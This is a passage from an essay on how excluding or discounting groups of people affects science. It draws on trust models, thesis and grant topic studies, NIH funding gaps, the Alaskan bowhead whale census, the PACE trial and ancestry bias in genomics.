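Huang (2023), in *Landscapes and Bandits*, combined the two kinds of model. Teams of nine agents search 2,000 solutions, and each time an agent examines a solution, it gets an imprecise estimate of the solution's value. Agents accept estimates from colleagues they trust, and re-examine solutions that only distrusted colleagues have examined. A typical random team had about 11 of the 12 possible step sizes, and a typical expert team had about 6.

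Moderate imprecision improved the results when there was some distrust, because agents who got different estimates of the same solution explored in different directions. It also let random teams beat expert teams on more kinds of landscape. Distrust helped expert teams most, since their members kept reaching the same solutions and could correct one another's estimates, while members of random teams seldom reached the same ones. Huang concludes that a team whose members already use varied methods has less to gain from distrust, so the benefits of the two kinds of diversity do not simply add up.

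Huang's model set no limit on how long agents could search, so checking a colleague's work did not reduce the time they had to find new solutions. If they had a fixed budget, as real laboratories do, each repeated measurement would leave less time for new solutions, and distrust would probably look less useful.

### Discrimination between collaborators

These models take the distrust between groups as given. In *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, Rubin and O'Connor (2018) instead use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study how unfair treatment can develop when scientists work together. They found that small minorities may be more likely to face discrimination from collaborators.

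This can happen through bargaining over credit, such as whose name goes first on a paper. Suppose that 10 of the 100 scientists in a field belong to a minority and that scientists pair up at random. A minority member's partner comes from the majority about 91% of the time, but a majority member's partner comes from the minority only about 10% of the time. Minority members therefore adapt sooner to what the other group demands, and may learn to accept less credit before the majority learns to demand less. Nobody needs to be prejudiced for this to happen, so it could be unfair without being a testimonial injustice.

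Rubin and O'Connor also found that discrimination can lead people to collaborate mostly within their own group. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest that losing mixed teams might slow scientific progress. That suggestion is less certain, because Fazelpour and Rubin's simulations suggest that separation can sometimes help a community avoid early mistakes. Separation could still harm research if the groups have different skills, which Fazelpour and Rubin did not model.

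### From the models to real fields

O'Connor answered "maybe" when Nautilus asked whether models of inequity play out in the real world. O'Connor thinks the models at least show how easily inequity can emerge, but does not conclude from them that bias is unimportant. Rosenstock and colleagues are similarly cautious about bandit models. They treat an effect in such a model as a reason to look for it in real communities, and as a stronger reason if the effect persists when the model's settings change. But nobody knows which settings best describe which real communities.

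Fazelpour and Steel argue that a model need not show an effect at every setting, as long as it shows the effect where studies of people find it. Their own model does fairly well by this test, since experiments also suggest that diversity helps most when groups are about equal in size and the task is complex. But some studies have found that adding a few women to a mostly male group makes it perform worse, which their model does not predict. The model leaves out some of the harms of distrust, such as people leaving the group.

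The models therefore show how ignoring people could help or harm research, but they cannot be used to estimate how large these effects are. A trust factor of 0.025 does not correspond to any measured level of prejudice in a hospital. To apply the bandit model to a real dispute, one would need to know how much data each study produces, who reads whose work, and how much better one treatment is than the other. Citations give some evidence of who reads whom, but the researchers are still trying to find out how much the treatments differ.

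These results count against the claim that discounting people always makes a community less accurate. Unfair exclusion could still lower the quality of research on average, because discounting helps only in some settings, mainly when the problem is hard. Bandit models also measure only how accurate a community's beliefs become. The modeller chooses the two treatments in advance, and no agent can propose a third or question the choice of disease.

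## How exclusion narrows the questions science asks

Real scientists choose what to study, unlike the agents in a bandit model. If people from different groups tend to choose different questions, excluding a group will leave some questions with few people studying them. To find out whether choices differ by group, researchers have compared what different groups write about in theses, papers, patents and grant applications.

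### New combinations of ideas

Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *The Diversity-Innovation Paradox in Science*, analysed the abstracts of about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They used software to pick out the terms most characteristic of each research topic, then counted the pairs of terms that each thesis was the first to link. In 1987, for example, Lilian Bruch's thesis on viruses was the first to link "HIV" with "monkey", and later theses used that link 47 times. The average thesis introduced nine new links, but about a fifth of theses introduced none, and about half of the new links never appeared in a later thesis.

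Students introduced more new links when their gender or race was less common in their discipline. Women introduced more than men, and non-white students more than white students. Later theses reused the links of women and non-white students less often. The differences in novelty and uptake are both small, around 10% or less on the study's graphs, and with so many theses even a slight difference is statistically significant. The comparison of uptake leaves out every thesis whose links nobody reused, so it does not show whose work other students ignored completely.

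The team then followed the students' careers, counting those who later supervised a doctorate at an American university as research faculty. The odds of becoming research faculty were about 5% lower for students whose gender was in the minority in their discipline and 25% lower for those whose race was. Novel theses improved all students' chances, but improved these students' chances less. The relative gap between gender minorities and majorities in the chance of becoming faculty was about 3.5% for theses of median novelty and 9.5% for exceptionally novel ones.

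Staddon objects that a new idea may be wrong. The study doesn't test whether a link is true or useful, so later students may have ignored some links for good reasons. He thinks a link's later success is probably a better guide to its quality than its novelty. The study's own checks give him some support, since experts who looked at links between distant concepts found 15% to 20% of them hard to make sense of.

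But uptake is a poor measure of quality too. Links between distant concepts were much less likely to catch on, perhaps because few people know both subjects well enough to use them. Students from the minority gender introduced slightly more of these links. The data fit both Staddon's explanation and the team's, which is that other scholars discount minorities' ideas. Experts could help to decide between the two explanations by rating a sample of links without knowing who introduced them.

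The career results are open to a similar objection. The team compared students from the same university, discipline and year, but had no measure of thesis quality, interest in an academic job, or family duties. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

In *The Innovation Recognition Paradox*, Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding about women. They examined 261,452 papers that American scholars had published alone, and estimated separately how surprising each paper's combination of concepts and its combination of cited sources were. Women's papers combined sources from distant fields in more surprising ways, while men's papers had more surprising combinations of concepts, which is closer to what Hofstra and colleagues had measured. The women's lead on sources was about five times as large as the men's lead on concepts. Women's papers also appeared in less prestigious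 journals than equally innovative papers by men.

The two studies may disagree because people who publish alone are a selected subset of those who write theses, or because one study counted first appearances and the other estimated surprise. We therefore can't safely conclude that women's research is more novel in general. There is better evidence that men and women differ in which terms they combine, but a new combination of terms is not necessarily a new question.

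### Who studies which topics

In *Intersectional inequalities in science* (2022), Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues examined the topics of 5.4 million articles published from 2008 to 2019 whose first authors worked in the United States. They used census data on how people with each surname describe their race to divide each article among racial groups. If 70% of people with the first author's surname are Black and 30% are white, the article counts as 0.7 of an article by a Black author and 0.3 of one by a white author. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so this method probably understates the real differences between groups.

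Software sorted the health articles into 200 topics and those in the social sciences and humanities into 300. Black authors were most over-represented in topics such as racial discrimination, health disparities and sexually transmitted diseases, and Latino authors in topics such as immigration and political identity. Women wrote a large share of the articles on pregnancy, nursing and gender-based violence. White authors were spread most evenly, partly because they wrote most of the articles, so their share of any topic could not differ much from their share overall.

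Topics with more white and Asian men among their authors tended to receive more citations. Topic did not explain the whole difference, however, because men in health research also received more citations than women who wrote on the same topics.

Kozlowski and colleagues estimated what American researchers would have written if authors over the previous 40 years had matched the population in the 2010 census. There would have been 29% more articles on public health, 26% more on gender-based violence, 25% more on gynaecology and 18% more on mental health. They call this scenario coarse. It assumes that people who never became scientists would have chosen the same topics as scientists from their group. If the number of scientists had stayed the same, they would also have written less about other topics, so the estimate describes a different balance of topics rather than extra knowledge. White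 authors already wrote about nearly every topic, so exclusion probably reduces the attention some topics get rather than eliminating them.

### Inventors and women's health

Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson found a similar pattern in American medical patents from 1976 to 2010. They used the National Library of Medicine's indexing software to classify 441,504 patents as focused on women's health, men's health or neither. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health, according to IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021). In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions for women over the period, an increase of 12%.

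Some of this difference exists because women are more likely to enter fields such as gynaecology. But it also appears within narrow areas, such as research on a single heart rhythm disorder, where women were more likely to see ways to adapt inventions to women's needs. The difference is smaller in published research than in patents. Koning reports that female scientists' discoveries were 12% more likely than men's to benefit women.

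An earlier study by the same researchers suggests that it matters who leads the research. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) found that when women's share of the inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. This happened only when women led the teams, not when more women worked in supporting roles. The result fits Hookway's distinction between informants and participants, since a laboratory can employ women and rely on their measurements without letting them choose the problem.

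These comparisons do not prove that putting a woman in charge changes what a team invents. A company that already wants to develop a treatment for endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, may look for a woman to lead the work. The number of patents is also a poor measure of how much the inventions helped patients. Still, the researchers compared inventors working on the same diseases with the same technologies, which rules out many other explanations.

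### The funding gap at the National Institutes of Health

Scientists need funding to pursue most questions. From 2000 to 2006, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 29.3% of white scientists' applications for its main research grant but only 16.1% of Black scientists'. In 2011, the economist Donna Ginther and colleagues reported that a gap of about 10 percentage points remained after they accounted for applicants' education, training, employers, publications and earlier grants. In *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*, Ginther, Basner and colleagues (2018) used 2,397 of the biographical sketches that applicants submit and found that a fuller account of applicants' publications narrowed the gap.

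Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, studied 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 to find at which stage the funding gap between Black and white scientists arises. NIH funded 17.7% of white scientists' applications and 10.7% of Black scientists'. Reviewers discuss and score roughly the better half of the applications, and NIH's institutes then decide which to fund. When scores were similar, the institutes treated Black and white applicants alike. But reviewers were less likely to discuss Black scientists' applications, and gave them worse scores when they did.

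Topic also played a part. Software sorted the applications into 150 clusters by subject. Eight of these clusters contained 37.5% of Black scientists' applications, and six of the eight had unusually low award rates. Typical words in the eight clusters included "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "adolescent". Across all 150, award rates ranged from 7.5% for a cluster about ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one about the sense of smell.

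Hoppe and colleagues concluded that topic choice accounts for over 20% of the funding gap, but this figure covers only the applications that reviewers discussed. Among those, a Black scientist's chance of an award was 3.2 percentage points lower than a comparable white scientist's, and controlling for topic reduced the difference to 2.5 points. The gap was larger at the earlier stage, when reviewers chose which applications to discuss, and controlling for topic reduced it only from 8.6 points to 8.2. Black scientists also did worse than white scientists who proposed similar topics.

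The researchers suspected that reviewers undervalued certain topics. The experiment that put different names on the same 48 proposals could not have detected this, because changing the name left the topic the same. Papers from the least successful topics were typically more influential, as measured by citations, than papers from the most successful ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if reviewers were marking down weak fields. This may be because only the very best proposals in the less successful topics won funding, but that explanation is less convincing because review scores did not predict how influential a project's papers would be.

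*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, a 2021 reanalysis of the data by Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, found another explanation. Michael Lauer, an NIH official, had also worked on the 2019 study. NIH consists largely of separate institutes with their own budgets and priorities, so an application competes mainly with others at the same institute. The reanalysis covered 96,697 first-time applications and compared the 15 topics that accounted for half of Black scientists' applications with all other topics.

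| | The 15 topics | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that reviewers discussed | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| Median score (lower is better) | 40 | 39 |
| Applications that NIH funded | 8.2% | 8.8% |

Reviewers treated the two sets of topics almost equally, but applications on the 15 topics more often went to institutes with lower award rates. Black scientists led 0.7% of applications to the National Eye Institute, which funded 15.5% of the applications it received. They led 14.8% of applications to the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, which funded 6.2%. Once Lauer and colleagues accounted for each institute's award rate, topic no longer predicted funding.

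This is good evidence that reviewers' preferences were not the main reason for the lower funding of these topics. Topic still matters, because it largely determines which institute receives an application, and a scientist who wants to study health disparities still has a lower chance of getting a grant. The institutes' award rates also do not explain most of the racial gap. Controlling for them weakened the association between having a Black lead scientist and missing out on funding by only 14%, so reviewers might still be treating Black applicants unfairly for reasons unrelated to topic.

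### Injustice without a prejudiced judge

Suppose one scientist proposes to study glaucoma and another proposes to study high blood pressure in poor Black neighbourhoods. The first proposal goes to the eye institute and the second to the minority health institute, and fair reviewers place each in the top 10% at its institute. If both institutes fund proposals strictly in order of merit at the rates above, only the glaucoma study gets a grant.

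Nobody has disbelieved the second scientist, so this is not testimonial injustice on Fricker's definition. Anderson's wider view does not obviously cover it either, because it concerns how institutions judge credibility, and the institute agrees the proposal is excellent. If there is an injustice, it is more likely to be distributive, and its main victims would be the people who need the research rather than the scientist. Irzık and Kurtulmuş's requirements for a just science apply to such cases even when every reviewer is fair.

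Unequal award rates alone do not establish an injustice of this kind. An institute's rate falls when more scientists apply to it, whether or not the public needs more research on its subject. The minority health institute's smaller budget does not fully explain the contrast between these two institutes either. In 2015 the eye institute had $684 million and the minority health institute had $269 million, but the eye institute also received about two and a half times as many of the applications in the reanalysis, so the two budgets were almost equal relative to those applications. The minority health institute may have spent more of its money on other kinds of grant, which could also have helped the people it serves.

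Comparing spending with need would be more useful. *The 100-Miles for QVOICES* reports that NIH spent 0.1% of its budget from 1989 to 2014 on research about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people that did not concern HIV, and 0.8% in 2020. The early figure looks very low for groups with higher rates of some cancers and of drug and alcohol use. But gay men also benefit from general cancer research, so the right share is not just their share of the population. It also depends on what knowledge they need that general research cannot provide. Whether the budget was fair depends too on whether they had any say in setting it. If they lacked important knowledge because officials never consulted them, the budget could be unjust even if no official was prejudiced.

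### Free choice and steering

Kozlowski and colleagues think white authors are spread evenly across topics because they have a "privilege of choice", while other scientists have fewer topics open to them. But a Black epidemiologist may study racial disparities because she considers them the most important problem in her field. Patricia Bath, the first Black woman to receive an American medical patent, seems to have chosen her topic freely. She invented a laser treatment for cataracts after noticing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to go blind.

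Other scientists may have less freedom to choose their topics. A department might hire Latino scholars only to teach about Latin America, or a student might give up a project after a supervisor warns that nobody will fund it. Such steering can look exactly like free choice in a count of articles by topic.

Whether scientists choose their topics or are assigned them affects the argument that exclusion makes science worse. If they choose topics because of what they have lived through, excluding them removes questions that others are less likely to ask, as the argument's third premise implies. But if institutions assign topics by identity, the count reflects what institutions expect of each group and is weak evidence of what its members would have asked. Admitting more of them might then add very little breadth until they could choose their own topics.

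Steering is easier to recognize when scientists change topics in response to a change in outside pressure, as happened in the United States in 2025. That January, executive orders targeted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and what they called "gender ideology", and federal agencies began to review and cancel grants. According to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026), the National Science Foundation abruptly withdrew two grants for GenderMag, a project on gender and software, a few weeks after approving its latest annual report. Some researchers had to change direction to keep supporting their students and publishing.

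NIH also stopped some studies before they could produce any evidence. *Understanding social context in HIV and drug use via community-informed computational modeling* describes a plan to survey 2,700 transgender women and young men who have sex with men in five cities about how the people and places in their lives affect their risk of HIV. NIH terminated the study in March 2025, just before the team began recruiting participants.

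A government is entitled to change its research priorities, and no scientist has a right to public money for a favourite topic, so ending a grant for a good reason is not epistemic exclusion. But the reasons officials gave are open to question. NIH also cancelled grants for doctoral students, and *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* reports that termination letters for NIH grants used language suggesting the projects were unscientific and of low value. That is a judgement about quality rather than a change of priorities, and it would need evidence about each project because these grants had already passed expert review.

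### When the words change

Many research projects kept their funding but dropped certain terms from their public summaries. In March 2025, NIH told its staff to look for DEI language in grants that did not support DEI activities and to ask the scientists for a version without it. A federal court struck down the directives in June. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) tracked the public summaries of 37,790 continuing grants. Of the 5,461 that had contained at least one term from a list NIH later used to screen applications, 39.7% contained none a year later. In the previous year, fewer than 0.1% of such summaries had lost all their listed terms.

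The edits changed official statistics, because NIH uses software that reads the text of its grants to calculate how much it spends on each subject. Of the projects that NIH continued to fund and had previously counted as minority health research, the software still counted 99.4% of those whose summaries had not changed, but only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group.

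Some of the research may also have changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a group, and judged that 49 had rewritten aims concerning that group. The reviewers were two of the study's authors and a colleague, all of whom knew its purpose, so outside reviewers might have judged some cases differently. A rewritten aim also does not prove that the research itself changed, and clinical trial registers still listed some of the trials as active.

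Xie and colleagues found a different pattern for grants that named sexual and gender minorities. NIH was 37.8 percentage points more likely to terminate these grants outright than other grants, after adjustment for institute, grant type and the number of listed terms. Rewording a summary could not protect a project if officials objected to the people it studied.

Scientists may also have reworded applications before anyone asked them to. In 2003, after members of Congress questioned grants for research on sexuality and HIV, some of the investigators removed words that critics might search for, so keyword searches could no longer show whether funding had fallen. This affects most of the research on who studies what, because Hofstra, Hoppe, Kozlowski and their colleagues all identified topics from the words scientists used. Anyone who repeats their work on American grants from 2025 onwards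 could conclude that research on minorities has shrunk when some of it has only been renamed. To tell the difference, they would need records that the edits did not change, such as data on whom each trial enrolled.

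## How exclusion narrows the evidence science uses

Once scientists have a question, they must decide what to observe, whom to ask and how to score the answers. If they leave people out at this point, their evidence may be incomplete or their results wrong. Usually nobody can tell, because nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the problem. Whale counts in Alaska are an exception, because scientists later looked for the whales that hunters had told them about.

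### Counting whales under the ice

Every spring, bowhead whales migrate past Point Barrow, at the northern tip of Alaska. They follow leads, long cracks of open water in the sea ice, and the Iñupiat, an Indigenous people of the region, hunt them for food. In 1976 and 1977, American government scientists camped beside the lead nearest the shore and counted 352 and 327 whales. According to Tillman's *A Scientific Perspective of the Bowhead Whale Problem*, they raised these counts to 762 and 715 to allow for the hours when nobody could keep watch. The scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling, put the population at 600 to 2,000, with a best estimate of 1,300, or 7% to 11% of its size before commercial whaling.

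The hunt had also grown. Hunters landed about 10 whales a year from 1945 to 1969 and about 30 a year from 1970 to 1977. In 1977 they struck another 82 whales but did not land them, and nobody knew how many of those died. The IWC voted 16 to 0 in June 1977 to ban the hunt. It had not heard from the whaling communities, as Åman points out in *On the edges of extinction*. In December it replaced the ban with a quota of 12 whales landed or 18 struck, whichever came first.

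Whaling captains thought the scientists' count of bowhead whales was far too low. North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice* quotes the captain Harry Brower Sr.: "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting." Huntington (2000), in *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science*, reports that the hunters rejected the scientists' assumptions that every whale passed within sight of the camp and that whales stopped migrating when the lead (the channel of open water in the ice) closed. The hunters walked on the ice when the lead was closed and took boats to the pack ice on its far side, and they saw whales in both places.

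In the 1980s, scientists tested these claims with aircraft and hydrophones (underwater microphones). A call reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different time, so several together can locate the whale. *Observations on the Ice-Breaking and Ice Navigation Behavior of Migrating Bowhead Whales* (George, Clark and colleagues, 1989) describes 31 hours in May 1984 when ice covered nearly all the water. The hydrophones located at least 139 whales, while observers saw 3. Over four days in 1985, an estimated 665 whales passed and observers saw 117. The whales breathed by pushing up through ice as much as 18 centimetres thick.

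The hunters were also right that many whales passed far from the ice edge. *Passive acoustic location of bowhead whales in a population census* reports that 68% of 182 located sounds came from more than two kilometres away, while only 1% of the whales observers saw were that far out. One whale can make many sounds, so the 68% is not a proportion of whales. But *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* reports that aerial surveys also placed 42% of whales more than two kilometres from the ice edge.

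The best estimate of the bowhead population in 1977 was probably too low by a factor of three or four. NOAA Fisheries' estimate for 1978 is 4,765, with a standard error of about 30%. The current figure in the agency's *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)* (2024) is 15,229, nearly twelve times the 1977 estimate, but much of that difference is real growth. The population grew by about 3.7% a year from 1978 to 2011.

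*What Tradition Teaches* treats a 1991 survey estimate of 8,000 whales as confirming the hunters' figure of 7,000, but this ignores population growth between the two estimates. If the hunters meant the population in 1977, their figure was probably too high, though closer than the scientists'. The hunters had watched how whales behave, but nobody could see the whole population, so their testimony was more reliable about behavior than about numbers.

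The IWC treated the communities unfairly by deciding on their food supply without hearing them. It is less certain that scientists did them a testimonial injustice. NiCHE's *Bowhead Whaling Bans, Environmental Activism, and Adaptation Among Iñupiat Peoples in Alaska* reports that scientists rejected the hunters' claims because the hunters lacked scientific knowledge, which resembles what happened to Rosa. But the committee knew that its counters might have missed whales that were submerged or far offshore, which is partly why it gave a wide range. The hunters also had an interest in a high count, and overestimating a small population could have led to its extinction. These were good reasons to check the hunters' claims before relying on them, but not to exclude the hunters from the discussion.

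Ignoring Iñupiat whalers made the evidence on bowhead whale numbers less complete and the estimate less accurate, and the International Whaling Commission's (IWC) hunting ban caused food shortages. The estimate was corrected after the hunters' own commission, and then the Iñupiat-led borough government, took over the census in the early 1980s. Scientists learned from the whalers about the whales' travel under the ice, according to Alaska Public Media's *To get count on bowhead whales, North Slope scientists head out* (2019). The borough reports that the corrections roughly doubled the estimates and that the IWC raised the quota.

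The borough had an interest in a higher number, but later work supports the higher number. In 2019, a count from the ice gave 14,025 whales and a separate aerial survey gave 17,175. *Bowhead and Beluga Distribution and Abundance Aerial Survey Field Report, 2025* (Goetz, Brower and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 survey that the borough also co-led and helped fund. That survey has not yet produced a new estimate.

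People retell this case because the hunters were right, so it does not show how often local knowledge is right. Huntington warns that traditional knowledge, like science, is sometimes wrong, and that accepting it without question is as foolish as rejecting it without question. The hunters' claim was also unusually easy to test, because a whale under the ice makes sounds that a microphone can record.

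### The PACE trial

The dispute over the PACE trial is harder to resolve. It concerns chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as ME/CFS, a disabling illness of unknown cause that exertion typically makes worse. The trial assigned 641 patients from six British clinics at random to four groups. All of them received specialist medical care, and three groups also received a therapy:

- **Cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT)** aimed to change how patients thought about and responded to their symptoms.
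- **Graded exercise therapy (GET)** gradually increased their activity.
- **Adaptive pacing therapy** taught them to stay within the limits of their energy.

Michael Sharpe, Kimberley Goldsmith and Trudie Chalder, who worked on the trial, summarize its main result in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. After 12 months, patients who received CBT or GET reported less fatigue and better physical functioning than patients in the other two groups.

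Both main measures were questionnaires. One scored fatigue, and the other scored physical functioning from 0 to 100, with higher scores for people who could do more. The investigators published a protocol that set thresholds on these scales for counting a patient as improved or recovered. They later compared average scores instead of counting improved patients, and loosened the definition of recovery.

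The change to the definition of recovery drew the most criticism. According to *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*, a critique of a German assessment of these treatments, the investigators lowered the physical functioning score needed for recovery from 85 to 60 and raised the maximum score for entering the trial from 60 to 65. The critique's conclusion that a patient could be ill and recovered at the same time is overstated, because patients also had to feel much better overall and no longer meet the trial's definition of the illness. But a patient could enter with a score of 65, fall to 60 and still pass the physical part of the test for recovery.

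Patients were among the first to notice such problems. One of them, Alem Matthees, requested the trial's data under freedom of information law. Queen Mary University of London, which oversaw the trial, spent almost £250,000 resisting the request, but in 2016 a tribunal ordered it to release the data. Carolyn Wilshire, Tom Kindlon and colleagues then applied the original protocol as closely as they could and published their fullest reanalysis, *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, in 2018. The table compares the recovery rates the investigators published in 2013 with those the critics calculated.

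| Group | Recovered, revised definition | Recovered, original definition |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | 22% | 7% |
| GET | 22% | 4% |
| Adaptive pacing | 8% | 2% |
| Medical care alone | 7% | 3% |

Under the original definition, the differences in recovery between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. About 20% of patients who received CBT or GET met the original criteria for improvement, compared with 10% of those who received medical care alone. Wilshire and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, because making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and found that this difference was not statistically significant.

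The investigators replied that they had changed the main measures before examining the outcome data, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees. They argued that average scores use more information than a threshold does, and that a recovery score of 85 would have excluded about half of working-age adults. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, argue that the two sides disagree because the investigators treated the protocol as a preliminary plan they could improve, while the critics consider it a contract.

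The investigators have a fair defence of the change to average scores, since researchers can reasonably improve a measure before they see the results. But outsiders could not easily check this defence at the time, because Walwyn, Potts and colleagues (2013) published the plan, *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise*, more than two years after the main results. The new definition of recovery is harder to defend, because a patient could count as recovered with a lower physical functioning score than at the start, which few readers would expect.

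Another dispute concerns whether the improvements were real. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and a therapy that encourages people to think differently about symptoms may change their answers without making them healthier. Results on less subjective measures were mostly disappointing. After GET, patients walked about 35 metres further in six minutes than those who had medical care alone, but neither therapy improved fitness or returned more people to work.

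Many patients also report that GET made them worse. The trial does not support this for GET as its own therapists delivered it. According to *A scoping review of 'Pacing' for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, physical functioning worsened in 11% of the GET group, 18% of the group given medical care alone and 25% of the pacing group. But at a later follow-up, which 75% of participants answered, the pacing group had improved about as much as the CBT and GET groups. Some patients had received CBT or GET after the trial ended, so those treatments may have helped them, or the original advantage may not have lasted.

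In 2007, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, recommended both CBT and GET for mild or moderate cases. In October 2021 it told clinicians not to offer programmes with fixed increases in activity, including GET, and to offer CBT only for managing symptoms, not as a cure. NICE had reviewed PACE and many other trials, and rated the evidence for these treatments as low or very low in quality. It also considered patients' reports of harm.

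The scientific dispute continued after the guidance. A 2019 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, had concluded that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue, but was uncertain about harm. Several PACE investigators have since argued that NICE misjudged the evidence, partly because CBT and GET also reduced post-exertional malaise, the worsening after effort that many patients consider the illness's main feature. *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* replies that the trial defined this symptom only as "feeling ill after exertion". Patients use the term for a decline that can follow trivial effort and often begins hours or days later. If this criticism is right, the trial's definition did not fit patients' experience, a mismatch of the kind that can produce hermeneutical injustice.

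Nobody disputes that recovery rates were much lower under the original definition, or that patients who received CBT or GET reported feeling better after a year. Researchers still disagree about whether those reports reflect better health, whether GET is safe outside a carefully supervised trial, and whether NICE gave the right advice.

The trial's main results depended on what patients reported, so it is too simple to say that the investigators didn't believe patients. The critics, many of them patients, wanted more weight given to walking distance and employment. The stronger complaint is that patients were not treated as fellow inquirers, in Hookway's sense, because it took years and a legal case before their specific, checkable objections could be tested. Refusing to share data does not prove prejudice, since universities also resist requests from other scientists. Patients were not wholly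 excluded, as a patient charity, Action for M.E., had helped to design the trial. But the delay made the public evidence less complete, and the revised recovery rates gave doctors and patients a misleading idea of what to expect.

### Whose genomes scientists study

Most participants in genetic studies have European ancestry. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a certain disease or trait. Researchers then add up the small effects of many variants to make a polygenic score, which predicts a person's risk. Segun Fatumo and colleagues reported in 2022 that 86% of participants in genomic studies had European ancestry, about 6% East Asian, 1.1% African and 0.8% South Asian. The European share had risen from 81% in 2016, and other counts have put it at around 95%. People of European descent make up about 16% of the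 world's population.

In 2019, Alicia Martin and colleagues measured one consequence, using genetic scores developed from British data to predict 17 traits such as height and blood counts. On average, the scores were about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for Europeans, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry.

A genetic score based on one group can be inaccurate for people with different ancestry, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a variant raises cholesterol by 10 units, but the study measures only a nearby marker that people often inherit with it. In the group studied, 90% of people with the marker have the variant, as do 10% of people without it, so people with the marker have cholesterol 8 units higher on average (9 − 1). In another group with a different ancestral history, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the difference is only 2 units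 (6 − 4). A score based on the first group would overestimate the marker's effect in the second by a factor of four.

Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues found in 2020 that the accuracy of polygenic scores also varies among people of similar ancestry, depending on their age, sex and social circumstances. Recruiting more widely would reduce the differences between ancestry groups but would not make the scores equally accurate for everyone.

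Narrow sampling has also caused mistaken diagnoses. In 2016, Arjun Manrai and colleagues examined genetic variants that laboratories had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart disease. Several were common among Black Americans and turned out to be harmless. Laboratories had told some patients, all of African or unspecified ancestry, that these variants caused the disease. The team calculated that including even a small number of Black Americans in the original comparison groups could have prevented the mistakes.

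Wider sampling can benefit everyone. In 2005 and 2006, Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that about 2.6% of the Black Americans they studied had variants that disabled the *PCSK9* gene. These people had much lower cholesterol and far less heart disease. The variants are very rare in white people, so a study of white Americans alone would probably have missed them. The discovery encouraged companies to develop drugs that block the gene's protein, and doctors now prescribe these drugs to patients of any ancestry.

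Leaving people out has clearly made the research less accurate, complete and useful, but nobody has disbelieved a speaker. Fricker's "pre-emptive" injustice, in which prejudice keeps hearers from ever asking someone, does not fit well either. In her terms, someone who gives blood for a genetic study is a source of information rather than an informant, so scientists who leave that person out lose data without judging the person's word.

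The gap is better understood as a distributive epistemic injustice. It resembles Irzık and Kurtulmuş's example of osteoporosis in men, which doctors lacked the knowledge to treat properly. On their account, such a gap can be unjust even if no geneticist is prejudiced, provided that society could reasonably have produced the missing knowledge and that it matters for health.

How much blame anyone deserves depends on the cause. Governments, charities and companies paid for large biobanks, which store samples and health records, in countries such as Britain, Iceland and Finland. It is not wrong for scientists to study their own country's residents, but researchers elsewhere use these collections because they are convenient, which makes the imbalance worse. Some analysts have also discarded data from a biobank's minority participants because mixing ancestries can produce false associations. Methods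 now exist to reduce this problem. Where those methods would work, discarding the data comes closer to epistemic exclusion, since scientists did not use what people had volunteered.

Other people decline to take part, sometimes because researchers have mistreated their communities. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave blood for diabetes research and later learned that scientists had used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Recruiting more members of such a group without giving them control over their samples could make the data more complete while repeating the original wrong.

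### Involving patients and communities

Some funders now require researchers to involve patients and the public in planning and running studies, as well as in supplying data. *Meaningful public involvement* (Krawczyk, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons for this. Some are based on people's right to a say in research that affects them or that their taxes pay for, and these would hold even if involvement did not change the results. Others are based on the prediction that involvement will improve research, which can be tested with evidence.

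The best evidence concerns recruitment. In 2018, Joanna Crocker and colleagues combined studies of whether involving patients and the public helps clinical trials to enrol participants. On average, involvement raised the odds that an eligible person would enrol by 16%, which would raise enrolment from 30% to about 33%, for example. The effect seemed larger when the people involved had lived with the condition, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. The evidence on whether involvement helped to keep participants in the trials was inconclusive.

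Involving patients can also change what researchers measure. In 2002, patients began attending the conferences of OMERACT, a group that sets standards for arthritis trials. They explained that fatigue, which trials of rheumatoid arthritis seldom measured, was among their worst symptoms. By 2007, OMERACT had recommended that these trials measure fatigue whenever possible. The patient-led survey of Long Covid similarly covered symptoms missing from early definitions.

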